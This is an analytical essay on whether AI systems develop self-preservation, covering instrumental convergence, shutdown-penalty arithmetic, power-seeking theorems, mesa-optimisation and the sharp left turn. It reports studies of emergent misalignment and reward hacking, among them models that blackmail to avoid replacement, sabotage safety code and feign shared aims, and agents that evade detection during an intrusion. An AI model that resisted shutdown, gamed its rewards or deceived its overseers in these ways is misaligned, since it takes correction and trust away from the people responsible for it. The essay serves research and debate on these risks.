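The elephants show that a clever animal can do without a dominance hierarchy, but not that it can do without self-preservation, since a female elephant will still run from a fire. Boudry quotes Pinker's joke that we already know of an advanced intelligence that evolved without the urge to conquer, namely women, but he concedes in a footnote that women also have a survival instinct and won't let other people tamper with their goals. An AI with no interest in rank could still be dangerous if it refused to let anyone switch it off or correct it.

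Of the four, Drexler is the most careful about causes other than evolution. In a note to his essay, he lists several ways an AI could come to preserve itself: training by reward, imitation of people, designs that maintain a goal over time, and economic pressure. He calls the result "contingent agency" and thinks people can manage it because it arises from particular conditions, not from intelligence itself.

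Language models learn from the writing of people who wanted to stay alive and get ahead, and Drexler expects them to imitate such behaviour when the context calls for it. Boudry gives the same explanation for experiments in which models resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced. Heylighen, by contrast, argues that published writing mostly condemns murder and theft, so a model that continues it plausibly will usually behave ethically. Both effects are probably real, and which one prevails may depend on what kind of writing the model's situation resembles, such as a thriller or an advice column.

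People can also preserve an AI that has no wish to survive. Estep (2026) observes in *Instrumental succession* that companies already protect their models from interference and acquire chips and energy for them. He expects this to transfer control to AI gradually, without the AI seeking it.

### Fetching the coffee

The best-known alternative cause is the usefulness of staying in operation. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems pursuing goals would tend to protect themselves, keep their goals unchanged, improve themselves and acquire resources, unless someone counteracted these tendencies. Bostrom developed the idea into the thesis of instrumental convergence, that many kinds of intelligent agent would probably pursue such means because they serve a wide range of final goals. Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch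 coffee, which has a reason to avoid being switched off because it couldn't then fetch the coffee.

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the Facebook exchange that followed when LeCun posted his article with Zador. Russell replied with a simple mathematical model in which a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. However small the risk from the human, the best plan includes pressing the button, even though nobody has given the robot hatred, ambition or an instinct for survival.

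Zador objected that killing people is rarely the best plan, because the survivors may retaliate, and that an all-powerful robot would have gentler options, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that we also want to avoid a robot that nobody can switch off.

LeCun had several replies:

- The robot has no further reason to preserve itself once the coffee arrives.
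- Only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards.
- People could add new safeguards as problems appeared, much as they pass laws.
- A machine's size and physical needs would leave it open to attack.
- A second AI, specialised in stopping the first, would win if it had similar computing power.

A commenter in *Debate between Yann Le Cunn, Stuart Russell and more* matched each reply to an existing line of safety research and said all of them are much harder than they look.

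LeCun compared a superintelligent machine without safeguards to a car without brakes, and asked why anyone would build one. He said that Facebook, where he worked, had stopped maximising clicks, and later time spent on the site, after seeing the side effects. Russell replied that the company had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system and found out afterwards. LeCun thought the episode unremarkable because the company had corrected the problem. But Facebook's system had no way to oppose the correction, so the episode does not settle their dispute over whether a more capable AI would oppose one.

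The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was unwilling to risk human existence on the remaining 0.1%. This seems fair, but it doesn't explain where a figure like 99.9% could come from.

### A robot and its off switch

Suppose a robot gets 100 points for finishing a task and will certainly finish if it stays on, but there is a 10% chance that somebody switches it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 90. Disabling the switch would take a little time, leaving a 99% chance of finishing and an expected score of 99. If disabling the switch carries a 20-point penalty, that score drops to 79, and the robot does better to leave the switch alone.

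More generally, if success is worth $V$ points and the chance of a shutdown is $p$, the penalty $F$ deters the robot when

$$F>(p-0.01)\,V$$

In the example, any penalty over 9 points is enough. But if the task is worth 1,000 points, the penalty has to exceed 90. If somebody is already reaching for the switch in the original example, $p$ is 100% and the robot has nothing to lose except the penalty, so the penalty has to exceed 99. If the robot thinks it has only a 40% chance of getting caught, a 20-point penalty averages out to 8 points, which is too little even in the original case. So LeCun is right that a simple safeguard can reverse the choice, but the size of the penalty has to suit situations that the designer may not have foreseen.

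The example assumes that the robot knows the switch exists, can predict what a shutdown would do to the task, and can think of a way to prevent it. It also assumes that the robot chooses its actions by comparing such predictions. A thermostat has a target too, but it can't do any of this.

The goal must also extend past the moment of shutdown, and the robot must be able to reach the switch. A robot whose goal covers only its next step gains nothing by protecting the rest of its journey.

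Finally, the example assumes that the robot values only the task until the penalty gives it another reason. Such a robot could understand what people want and still act against it, just as a burglar takes a television he knows the owner wants to keep. Pinker finds it absurd that an AI could be brilliant enough to rewire brains and still misunderstand what people want, since interpreting people's intentions is part of intelligence, but the example doesn't depend on the robot misunderstanding anyone.

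Russell's own remedy is to make the AI uncertain about what people want. Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of doing people 10 points of good and a 40% chance of doing 10 points of harm. If it disables its off switch and goes ahead, it expects to do 2 points of good. If it leaves the switch alone, and people stop it only when the plan is harmful, it expects to do 6, so it has a reason to keep the switch working. But if it is 99% sure that the plan is good, and thinks people judge correctly only 90% of the time, going ahead is worth 9.8 points and letting them decide is worth 8.9, so the remedy works only while the robot doubts its own judgement more than theirs.

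### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Alexander Turner took part in this argument as a mathematician. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, which he posted under the name TurnTrout, he often agreed with Russell and Bengio but thought the debate was so confused that it could disorient a newcomer.

In 2021 Turner and his colleagues published *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, which examines how many different goals would make it best to keep one's options open. Their agents move between the states of a simple model, and a goal assigns a reward to each state. They define power as how well an agent could do from its current position, averaged over many goals. One choice may leave open a matching copy of every option that another choice leaves, and possibly more. When it does, and the theorems' other conditions hold, shuffling any goal's rewards among the states in every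 possible way produces at least as many goals that favour the first choice as favour the second.

For example, suppose that an agent can accept a shutdown, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among ten others. Its reward depends only on the final state. If the 11 states have different rewards in random order, shutdown has the highest reward in one case out of 11, so staying on is best for about 91% of the goals.

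The theorems show that Russell's conclusion doesn't depend on anything special about coffee. But the 91% is a share of shuffled goals, not the probability that a real AI will resist a shutdown. Developers don't shuffle goals, and if they gave the highest reward to shutting down on request, the number of other final states would make no difference. The result is also about agents that choose perfectly, and it may fail if a goal depends on how an agent behaves rather than on where it ends up, as with a rule to obey every order to stop. Seeking power in this sense means keeping options open, as a person does by saving money, and it doesn't have to harm anyone.

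Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result in 2022 to many decision-makers that don't choose perfectly, as long as changing some of their settings can turn them towards different outcomes. The extension doesn't establish which settings training will produce. In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, also from 2022, Turner argued that reward is a signal that changes a model during training and need not become the trained model's goal. This criticism applies to using his theorems to predict what a trained AI will do.

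In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined Bostrom's thesis by supposing that an agent's desires are random. He found that rational agents would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their desires and give them more choices later. He didn't find a similar tendency towards the other means on Bostrom's list, and concluded that the argument gives at best weak support to a prediction of catastrophe. Gallow's result and Turner's theorems both suggest that there is a real tendency to keep options open, but neither establishes how strong it will be in a particular AI.

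### Too many possibilities to consider

Heylighen thinks instrumental convergence can't happen because no agent could do the necessary planning. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces $30^{60}$ sequences, or about $4\times10^{88}$, more than the number of particles in the universe. An AI trying to eliminate every obstacle to making paperclips would have to plan for far more possibilities, including hurricanes, termites and burrowing rodents. He says language models avoid searching so many sequences by considering only plausible next steps, which would never include feeding people into a paperclip factory.

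The arithmetic is right, and it rules out an agent that always finds the best possible plan. But chess programs can't examine $4\times10^{88}$ sequences either, and they beat every human. An agent can notice one obstacle without listing them all, and the robot in the example has only two options to compare.

Heylighen is more persuasive about the grotesque examples than the ordinary ones. A model trained on human writing is unlikely to generate a plan to turn people into paperclips. But competent people routinely keep backups, ask for more computing power and postpone interruptions at work, so a model could easily generate plans that include these steps.

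### Evolved drives and assigned targets

Boudry objects that the word "goal" has two meanings. He says evolved creatures have bundles of non-negotiable drives that persist in every context and are tied to a self that wants to survive, while a computer program has a narrow target that somebody gave it. He argues in Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* that people should make such targets conditional, so that an AI pursues them only while it is running and always subject to new instructions. Designers could also reduce its reward to zero if it resisted a shutdown.

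An AI that never evolved need not fear death as animals do. But instrumental convergence doesn't require an evolved drive, only an assigned goal and an AI that plans ahead to meet it.

Making the target conditional helps only if the condition removes the advantage of running for longer. An agent that has to answer each customer well gains nothing from another day in operation, but one that has to sell as many phones as possible while it is running will sell more if it keeps running. The zero-reward rule works in the robot example only while shutdown is uncertain, because resisting would then give up an expected 90 points. Once shutdown is certain, the robot will get nothing if it complies, so it loses nothing by resisting and may gain if nobody notices.

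Boudry also says that language models respond only when prompted and don't mind being interrupted. That describes chatbots better than it describes the agents of 2026. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the research organisation METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had about a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. To finish long tasks, an agent has to keep track of its goal and return to it after setbacks.

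Nate Soares uses "wanting" for this kind of behaviour, whatever is going on inside the system. He argues in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting* that systems that are good at long tasks tend to behave this way. He accepts that language models don't seem to have preferences that stay coherent over time, except in set-ups designed to produce them. But companies now sell set-ups that keep a model working towards one result for hours. The targets are still assigned, as Boudry says, but they are no longer so narrow or short-lived.

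### Chess engines that don't mind the plug

Boudry also uses his example of chess computers to argue against instrumental convergence. No chess computer has ever resisted being shut down when it was about to deliver checkmate. If intelligence by itself produced a desire to survive, we might have expected some sign of that desire by now.

The evidence is sound but limited. A chess program can only choose moves, and no legal move can stop its owner from unplugging it, so it meets almost none of the conditions in the robot example. Even if its playing strength doubled again, it would have no reason or ability to interfere with its owner.

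Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* opens with a chess-playing robot that would resist being turned off and try to break into other machines unless its designers took precautions. Unlike an ordinary chess program, this robot can think about the world outside the game, where more computers would help it play better.

Long-running agents resemble Omohundro's robot more than they resemble a chess program, at least in what they can think about. They can read emails about their own replacement, write code and use the internet. In 2019 LeCun could fairly reply that nobody had a good design for an autonomous machine that found new strategies in the real world, but that reply is much weaker now. Chess programs are still evidence against the claim that greater ability always brings a will to survive, but they don't show what happens once an AI can take its own shutdown into account when it plans.

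### Systems made of short-lived models

Drexler questions whether an advanced AI would have a self to preserve. He objected in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) to the habit of picturing advanced AI as a single rational agent. In a later essay, he points out that one AI product may call on dozens of specialised models, each doing a brief job and then stopping. The product can keep its knowledge and skills without containing any lasting individual that might want to survive.

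But an aim can outlast everyone who works towards it. An orchestra can keep performing even if all its members retire within 40 years. Russell made a related point in the 2019 debate when he described fossil-fuel companies as pursuing profit against the interests of humanity. A company consists of replaceable people, many of whom have little personal drive to increase its profits.

Long-running agents often work the same way. One model writes notes on its progress, and a fresh copy reads them and carries on. If the notes include a way around an interruption, the next copy may use it without any stake in its own survival. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 show some of what short-lived parts can accomplish. A reader of Boudry's essay noted that they used a swarm of temporary computing environments, which made the intrusion harder to detect.

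Drexler's better argument for such systems is that people can build points of control into them. In the arrangement he recommends, some models propose plans, people choose between the plans, other models carry out tasks with limited authority, and further models check the results. People can inspect the work at each handover. He says this would reduce the risks but not eliminate them. The arrangement also depends on companies keeping people at the decision points even when removing them would be faster.

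### An urge compared with a reason

An evolved drive and an instrumental reason can lead to the same action, such as hiding from someone who wants to destroy you, but they differ in most other respects.

| | Evolved drive to survive | Instrumental reason to survive |
|---|---|---|
| When it appears | Often early in life, before the animal can reason about death | When an agent sees that stopping would prevent it from reaching a goal |
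| What switches it off | Very little, though a stronger drive may override it | Finishing the task, a change of goal, or a large enough penalty |
| Whether it implies hostility | Not by itself, though selection may add aggression towards rivals | No, but the agent may harm people who are in its way |

A person standing behind thick glass at the top of a tower may feel terrified while knowing they are safe. The fear evolved because it usually helped, and it persists even when it is useless. An AI with only an instrumental reason to survive would have no drive that persists in this way. If its task were to fetch coffee, it would let people turn it off once the coffee arrived, as LeCun said, provided that it had no further task and that its goal didn't include keeping the coffee hot.

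In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026), a journalist asks Geoffrey Hinton about his remark that AI systems "want to survive like we do". Hinton answers that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise that it needs to survive. This reason for surviving differs from ours, because people want to live even when they have nothing in particular to do.

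The difference between an evolved drive and an instrumental reason matters for safety. A designer who found an instrumental reason could remove it by changing the task or the penalty, which is much easier than breeding the fear of death out of an animal. But an evolved drive usually appears early, as when a kitten hisses long before it can do much harm. By contrast, an agent with an instrumental reason to avoid being shut down might pass a thousand tests in which it had no access to its off switch, then interfere with the switch as soon as it gets access.

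## Human evolution as evidence about what AI training produces

An agent resists a shutdown only if it has a goal that the shutdown would interrupt, so whether a trained model resists depends partly on which goals training produces. Human evolution is the usual reason for doubting that a model will want exactly what its developers chose to reward. Natural selection favoured whatever left more copies of our ancestors' genes, yet people want food, sex, friends and status, and they use contraception to have sex without reproducing.

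### Optimisers that produce optimisers

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave this argument its technical vocabulary in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well on an objective stored inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches for parameters that reduce a model's error. It might produce a model that also searches, which they call a mesa-optimiser. Such a model has its own objective, which nobody wrote down.

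In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, developers train an agent to reach the door in a series of mazes where every door is red. The agent may learn to look for doors or to look for red things, and it gets a perfect score either way. In a maze with a blue door and some red objects, it may navigate skilfully to a red object instead of the door. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "inner alignment" for the task of matching the model's objective to the training objective. Outer alignment is the task of choosing a training objective that matches what people want.

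They also give a reason to expect that training will sometimes produce optimisers. Suppose that an environment contains $N$ kinds of situation, each needing its own strategy, and that training can supply $P$ units of effort. It can tune the model's response to each situation, or it can build an ability to work out responses on the spot. If building the ability to do $x$ units of search uses up $f(x)$ units of effort, each situation gets

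$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

Tuning has to be divided among all the situations, whereas all of the search capacity $x$ is available in each. Take $P=10{,}000$ and $f(x)=x^2$. With 20 kinds of situation, the best value of $x$ is 10, and tuning supplies 495 of the 505 units that each situation gets. With 200 kinds, the best choice is to put everything into search, which gives each situation 100 units, compared with 50 from tuning alone. Plants get by on fixed responses, but animals with brains can deal with situations their ancestors never met.

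Hubinger and colleagues use humans as an example of a mesa-optimiser with the wrong objective, but they do not put much weight on the comparison. A footnote calls it "an evocative analogy" that would not stand up to intense scrutiny, though also to some extent a proof that such a mesa-optimiser can arise.

### The sharp left turn

*A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022) uses the mismatch to forecast that at some point an AI's abilities will generalise far beyond its training, to fields such as physics and bioengineering, but its good behaviour will not. Soares calls this the sharp left turn. Humans reached the Moon without generations of selection among rocket engineers, so their abilities generalised very well. But when they became able to reason about fitness, they invented condoms rather than starting to eat and have sex for the sake of fitness.

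Soares thinks abilities generalise better than goals because accurate reasoning helps with almost any goal. Many different kinds of training therefore push a model towards accurate reasoning. Mistakes also lead to practical failures, as when a bridge falls down because of bad arithmetic. Nothing comparable pushes a model's goals towards ours, because an AI can have the wrong goals without being mistaken about any fact.

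Soares imagines a company that trains an AI to let certain characters in video games remove it from play, and finds that it also answers moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment is easy. Then the AI becomes far more capable, works out that staying in operation helps it achieve whatever it is pursuing, and stops letting people switch it off. Soares says in advance that good answers to moral questions would not reassure him, since a model can learn those as it learns any other answers. He admits that this is inconvenient, because people who doubt him now will probably go on doubting him until it is too late. He also grants that people can foresee the problem and adjust their training, which natural selection could not do.

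In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares add that the mismatch would be very hard to predict. Someone watching early humans look for ripe fruit might have guessed that their descendants would like sugar, but would probably not have guessed ice cream, let alone an artificial sweetener like sucralose. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's wants to be just as oddly related to its training, and think a superintelligent AI that got what it wanted would leave no room for people.

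In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith reviews this part of the book and asks whether strange motivations have to be dangerous. An accountant may care only about model trains and still be scrupulous with her clients' money. Likewise, an AI with strange motivations could be safe if it reliably refused to seize power to satisfy them. The argument therefore has to show both that an AI would have strange motivations and that its scruples would give way once it had the opportunity to seize power. Soares's forecast is about the second claim.

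### Matching the parts

Whether human evolution is evidence about what AI training produces depends on which parts of the two processes correspond. People have matched the genome either to the finished model's parameters or, as Byrnes did, to the set-up developers choose before training.

| Human evolution | Genome matched to the parameters | Genome matched to the training set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Developers trying out set-ups |
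| Genome | The model's parameters | The learning method, the model's layout and the rule for giving rewards |
| Newborn brain | The trained model at the start of a task | The model before training |
| A lifetime of learning | What the model picks up during a task | Training |
| Fitness | The training objective | What the developers hope to get |
| Hunger, pleasure and pain | The model's own goals | The training objective |
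| Life in the modern world | Use after release | A new training run on different data |

If the genome corresponds to an AI's parameters, contraception is a direct warning about AI training. Natural selection shaped humans for reproductive success, but in new circumstances their goals diverged from that objective. A trained AI's goals could diverge from its training objective in the same way.

If the genome corresponds to the training set-up, the same facts show a failure of outer alignment, because the brain rewards sweetness, warmth and company but has never rewarded fitness as such. Selection is then like a developer who wants accurate summaries but rewards short ones. A developer can at least try to reward accuracy instead.

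On this reading, we should ask how well people's wants match the rewards they experienced while growing up. They match fairly well, since people generally want what they have enjoyed before, but not perfectly. Many people, for example, refuse to try heroin even though they expect it to feel wonderful. A trained model might likewise not pursue its reward, although the human example suggests that its goals and its reward would not be completely unrelated.

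A model's parameters don't exactly match either a genome or a brain. They contain what the model has learned, as an adult's brain does, but gradient descent changes them directly, as selection changes a genome. Hubinger and colleagues describe a further difference, which they call an information funnel. Selection could shape the brain only through DNA, and the human genome would fit into less than a gigabyte, far too little to specify every connection between brain cells. This may have favoured a compact solution, such as a general ability to plan. Gradient descent sets each parameter individually, so the pressure towards a planner is weaker.

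### Pope on what selection shaped

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope compares the genome to the training set-up and concludes that the human case should not worry us at all. He argues that a hunter-gatherer and a modern city dweller are two separate training runs. They turned out differently because they grew up with different experiences, much as a model trained on French differs from one trained on Japanese. In his view, this difference is no evidence that a single model will change its behaviour after release.

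Pope adds that selection had very little control over what people learned. A brain that makes two adjustments a second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion between one round of selection and the next, and selection can't correct someone who starts learning the wrong thing during that time. To repeat this, a developer would have to build a learner whose rewards had nothing to do with human values, give it about a billion times as much optimisation as the outer process that shaped it, and not intervene while it learned. Pope compares evolution to a car company run by "insane space clowns" who used landmines as hubcaps, and argues that other companies don't need to study its explosions.

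*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that we don't normally dismiss a historical case just because we understand what caused it. If we did, we would have to discard almost every argument from precedent. Pope's rule would be reasonable if the cause we had identified were known to be the only one, so he would have to show that the gap between genetic fitness and what humans want had no cause that AI training shares.

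Pope's point about separate training runs also doesn't account for people who changed their behaviour as adults. Millions of women grew up before the contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960 and then started taking it. It gave them a new way to satisfy wants they already had. Pope could fairly answer that the pill didn't undo anything these women had learned, since their brains had never rewarded them for fitness. This makes contraception weak evidence about learning, though it is still evidence about selection.

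The comparison with AI may also be getting closer. An agent that works for hours, keeps notes and passes them to other agents is learning without any change to its parameters. It is nowhere near a billion steps ahead of its developers, who can also read the notes, but Pope's reply depends on that gap staying small. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), a review of the debate, traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how independently AI systems will act and how closely people will supervise them. Its conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

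### Cannell on eight billion people

Jacob Cannell argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that human evolution is a case of successful alignment. He judges selection by its results, and humans outnumber a typical great ape species by more than ten thousand to one. In his view, selection did not need every individual to aim at fitness, as long as the species did well. If intelligence regularly led species to stop reproducing, he says, we might expect to find the ruins of intelligent species that had died out this way. We haven't found any, though he accepts that we could not be here to look if it had happened to us.

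Readers replied that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, even when this reduces the total population. Suppose carriers of a gene leave 10% more offspring than non-carriers, but the gene reduces everyone's offspring as it spreads, by 30% once everyone carries it. The gene takes over, and a previously stable population then shrinks by 23% a generation ($1.1\times0.7=0.77$). Cannell considers this a quibble, because humans have not gone extinct and so have not failed by any measure.

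A process can get excellent results from creatures that don't share its objective. A salesman who cares only about his commission may make his employer rich, but only as long as the sales that earn him a commission also earn the employer a profit. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about the evolutionary argument, one speaker suggests that people who could move their minds into a better format would have no reason to keep their DNA. Human genes would then vanish after spreading very successfully, even though nobody wished them harm. If AI treated our interests as we treat our genes' interests, we could do extremely well for a long time and still have no protection if its goals stopped matching our interests.

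Birth rates have already fallen below replacement level in many countries. One reader answered that people who want large families will eventually make up most of the population, so selection will raise birth rates again. It may, but that would take many generations, and a developer with a misaligned AI can't count on having that long.

### Sotala on what selection favoured

Kaj Sotala argues in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and was never the target itself. On soot-covered trees, for example, dark moths survive better than pale ones, so selection favours dark wings, and fitness measures how strongly. In the same way, selection favoured people who liked sweet food, sex and company, and people still like all of them. Sotala concludes that, so far as the analogy holds, AIs should be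 more likely to keep doing what they were selected for.

He also disputes the common claim that sex reliably led to children until modern contraception. Cannell agrees with him about the history and dates the earliest forerunners of the condom to at least 5,000 years ago.

Natural selection had no single fixed target, but AI training can also lack one. When AI systems learn by playing against one another, the behaviour that earns a reward changes as their opponents improve.

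Sotala's conclusion is also only partly reassuring, because behaviour that was rewarded in the past can cause harm in new conditions. People who eat sugar until they get diabetes are still doing what selection favoured. Similarly, if raters reward a model for sounding confident, it may keep sounding confident when it gives wrong medical advice. This problem is still more manageable than the one in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, because a developer can find out which behaviour the raters rewarded, whereas nobody could have foreseen that humans would invent sucralose.

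### Turner on what a genome can specify

In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Alex Turner offers an explanation of why selection didn't simply make people want fitness. The genome lays down the brain's wiring before the brain has learned anything. It could connect a detector for cute faces to the nerve cells that come from the eye, because those are always in the same place. But a child has to learn the idea of death or of family, and the genome can't predict which cells will represent it. People blind from birth develop quite different brain areas, yet they care about others as much as sighted people do. Turner puts the chance that the genome can pick out several such ideas at about 3%.

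Developers have a similar difficulty, since they can't tell before training where a model will store its concept of honesty. But they can describe honesty in words, reward honest answers, and look inside the model afterwards, none of which selection could do. If the genome can't install affection directly, people must acquire it from fairly simple rewards and a lot of learning. That makes it a little more plausible that training could produce something similar.

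Turner's readers thought he underestimated what the genome can do. Animals regulated their hunger and sought mates long before they had complicated brains, so the genome could tie new learning to signals that the body already produced. A rough cue at the right moment can also be enough. A newly hatched gosling follows the first large moving thing it sees, which is nearly always its mother, and learns the details later. This sometimes fails, as it did for the goslings that followed the biologist Konrad Lorenz.

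*The heritability of human values* raises a different objection, that genetic differences partly explain why people's values differ. This is compatible with Turner's view, because genes that make one child more anxious than another could lead the two to learn different values even if no gene specifies a value.

If rough cues are usually enough for genes to guide brains, the relation between the two looks less like a disaster. *Biomimetic alignment* suggests studying it as a problem that evolution has partly solved, with a solution that AI researchers might copy.

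### How much one case can show

Human evolution proves that an optimising process can produce a planner whose aims differ from what the process optimised for, but it doesn't establish how often this happens. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that such processes produce mismatched aims 90% of the time or 30% of the time. If human evolution were a representative case, it would raise the probability of the 90% figure from 50% to 75%. Pope believes that evolution was bound to produce a mismatch for reasons specific to evolution. If there is a 50% chance that this is true, the probability rises only to about 59%.

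Examples from other animals add less evidence than you might expect from their number, because they all come from natural selection and the animals cannot understand what it favoured. Newly hatched sea turtles, for example, crawl towards the brightest horizon, which used to lead them to the sea, but now they often crawl inland towards the lights of hotels.

Animal breeding is closer to a second case, because breeders have an aim and can change what they select for. The Siberian foxes became tame because Belyaev and Trut selected for tameness. Dogs show a milder version of the human mismatch. Shepherds bred border collies to round up sheep, but many will also round up children, ducks or bicycles. They evidently like herding for its own sake rather than for the income it brings the shepherd. They are still friendly to the shepherd, though. Breeding works through the genome, like natural selection,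 and starts with an animal that already has drives, so it is a poor guide to what gradient descent will produce. It does show that selecting by behaviour can produce roughly the behaviour the breeder wanted, at least in an animal less intelligent than the breeder.

### Teaching a model one bad habit

Experiments on AI systems are better evidence than any of these animal examples. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues published an experiment similar to the hypothetical maze with red doors. They trained agents on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents often ran past it and kept going right, still dodging obstacles expertly. This supports Hubinger and colleagues, since the agents' skill generalised but the intended goal didn't. But developers could remove the ambiguity that caused this by varying the coin's position in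 the training levels.

Language models can learn much broader lessons than their training examples contain. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts.

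The model therefore learned more than it was trained to do, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. But the security course has no parallel in natural selection, because a gene spreads if it leaves more copies, and no explanation can change the effect of that selection. The result looks more like human upbringing, in which a child who lies in a game of bluff doesn't conclude that she is a liar.

Emergent misalignment is also far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 openly available models. It appeared after the models had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so stopping training sooner often prevented it. These findings support critics of the analogy, but larger models were more susceptible, and companies keep making models larger.

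Researchers disagree about what causes emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* attributes it to a pattern of activity, something like a character, that exists in the model before the harmful training. Blocking that pattern during training cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model that had had no harmful training raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) rejects explanations based on evil characters. It reports that answers were worse when the original model represented the question as more similar to the harmful training data. The correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. Pope predicted something like this in 2023, when he wrote that training a model to do something mainly makes it do similar things in similar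 circumstances.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats the question as open, because each explanation rests on different models and data. It also cites evidence that the measured rate changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. But both explanations make the surprising behaviour more predictable than the human taste for ice cream was, because the behaviour either comes from characters in the human writing the model was trained on or spreads to situations like those in training.

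### When cheating spreads

Betley and colleagues gave their model the bad examples, but a model can also discover bad behaviour itself through reward hacking, which means earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with rewards on tasks from Anthropic's own training where those cheats worked.

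The model learned to cheat. It also began to do other things that nobody had rewarded. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers gave it work on a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

They then repeated the training with an instruction that made cheating acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated almost every time it could, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%.

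Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, independently repeated the experiment with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They gave 103 programming problems incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by quitting before the tests ran or by writing the expected answers into its program. They then measured misbehaviour in simulated conversations and in two office scenarios. In one scenario, the model could blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system, and in the other it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules.

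Models that learned to cheat became clearly worse on these measures, while models that never learned to cheat did not. Models that cheated under an inoculating instruction scored about as well as those that never cheated. However, Jose and Stastny report that Golechha and colleagues (2026) found no measurable improvement from such instructions in the models they tested.

The spread of misbehaviour supports Yudkowsky and Soares's use of the analogy, because the reward shaped more than the behaviour it was attached to. The effect of the instruction supports Pope's side. The model cheated and was rewarded in both versions, so the difference must come from how the instruction framed the cheating. Developers can change that framing, which natural selection had no way to do.

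Jose and Stastny then tried to inoculate a model before the training instead of during it. They wrote about 56,000 artificial documents presenting reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws, and trained the model on them. This seemed to work, since the model spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debate and approved of its own cheating. But after learning to cheat, it behaved worse than models that had learned to cheat without seeing the documents. Its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models.

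That result is closer to what Soares fears. The model stated the right belief under every kind of questioning, but that belief still didn't govern how further training changed it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) gives another reason not to trust a good test result. It reports that common remedies for emergent misalignment can leave it hidden until a cue in the context brings it out.

None of these models became dramatically more capable during the experiment, so none of them tests the sharp left turn. Pope suggested that researchers start by randomly choosing an alignment technique and a method of improving a model's abilities, then measure whether adding the second weakens the first. He expects little interference. But Soares predicts trouble only when an AI goes far beyond what it was trained on, so the tests would have to include the most capable models, doing unfamiliar work in which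 they could gain something by disobeying.

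## What AI systems have done so far and whether selection explains it

AI agents have attacked one another in simulations, given away energy they needed to keep running, threatened people who planned to replace them and broken into a real company's computers. Animals do comparable things because of natural selection, but similar behaviour in AI systems can have other causes.

### Four explanations

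| Explanation | Why the system behaves this way | What we should observe |
|---|---|---|
| Selection among copies | Earlier systems that did so left more copies or successors | The behaviour spreads over generations, and variants without it die out |
| Instrumental reasoning | It helps with the system's current goal | It appears when it becomes useful and stops when the goal changes |
| Imitation of human text | People, or characters in stories, act this way in similar situations | It changes with the wording, even if the incentives stay the same |
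| Habits rewarded in training | Similar behaviour earned rewards | It gets stronger during training and may persist where it is useless |

Imitation weakens the argument that AI systems will lack evolved traits because their predecessors never had to struggle for survival. People have written about their evolved fear of death for thousands of years, and a model trained on that writing can act as if it had the same fear. It can pick up human kindness in the same way.

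The causes can also combine. A model might learn from human writing that careful workers keep backups, earn rewards in training for keeping them, and then make a spare copy of itself because this helps with a new task.

### Competing for food and for mates

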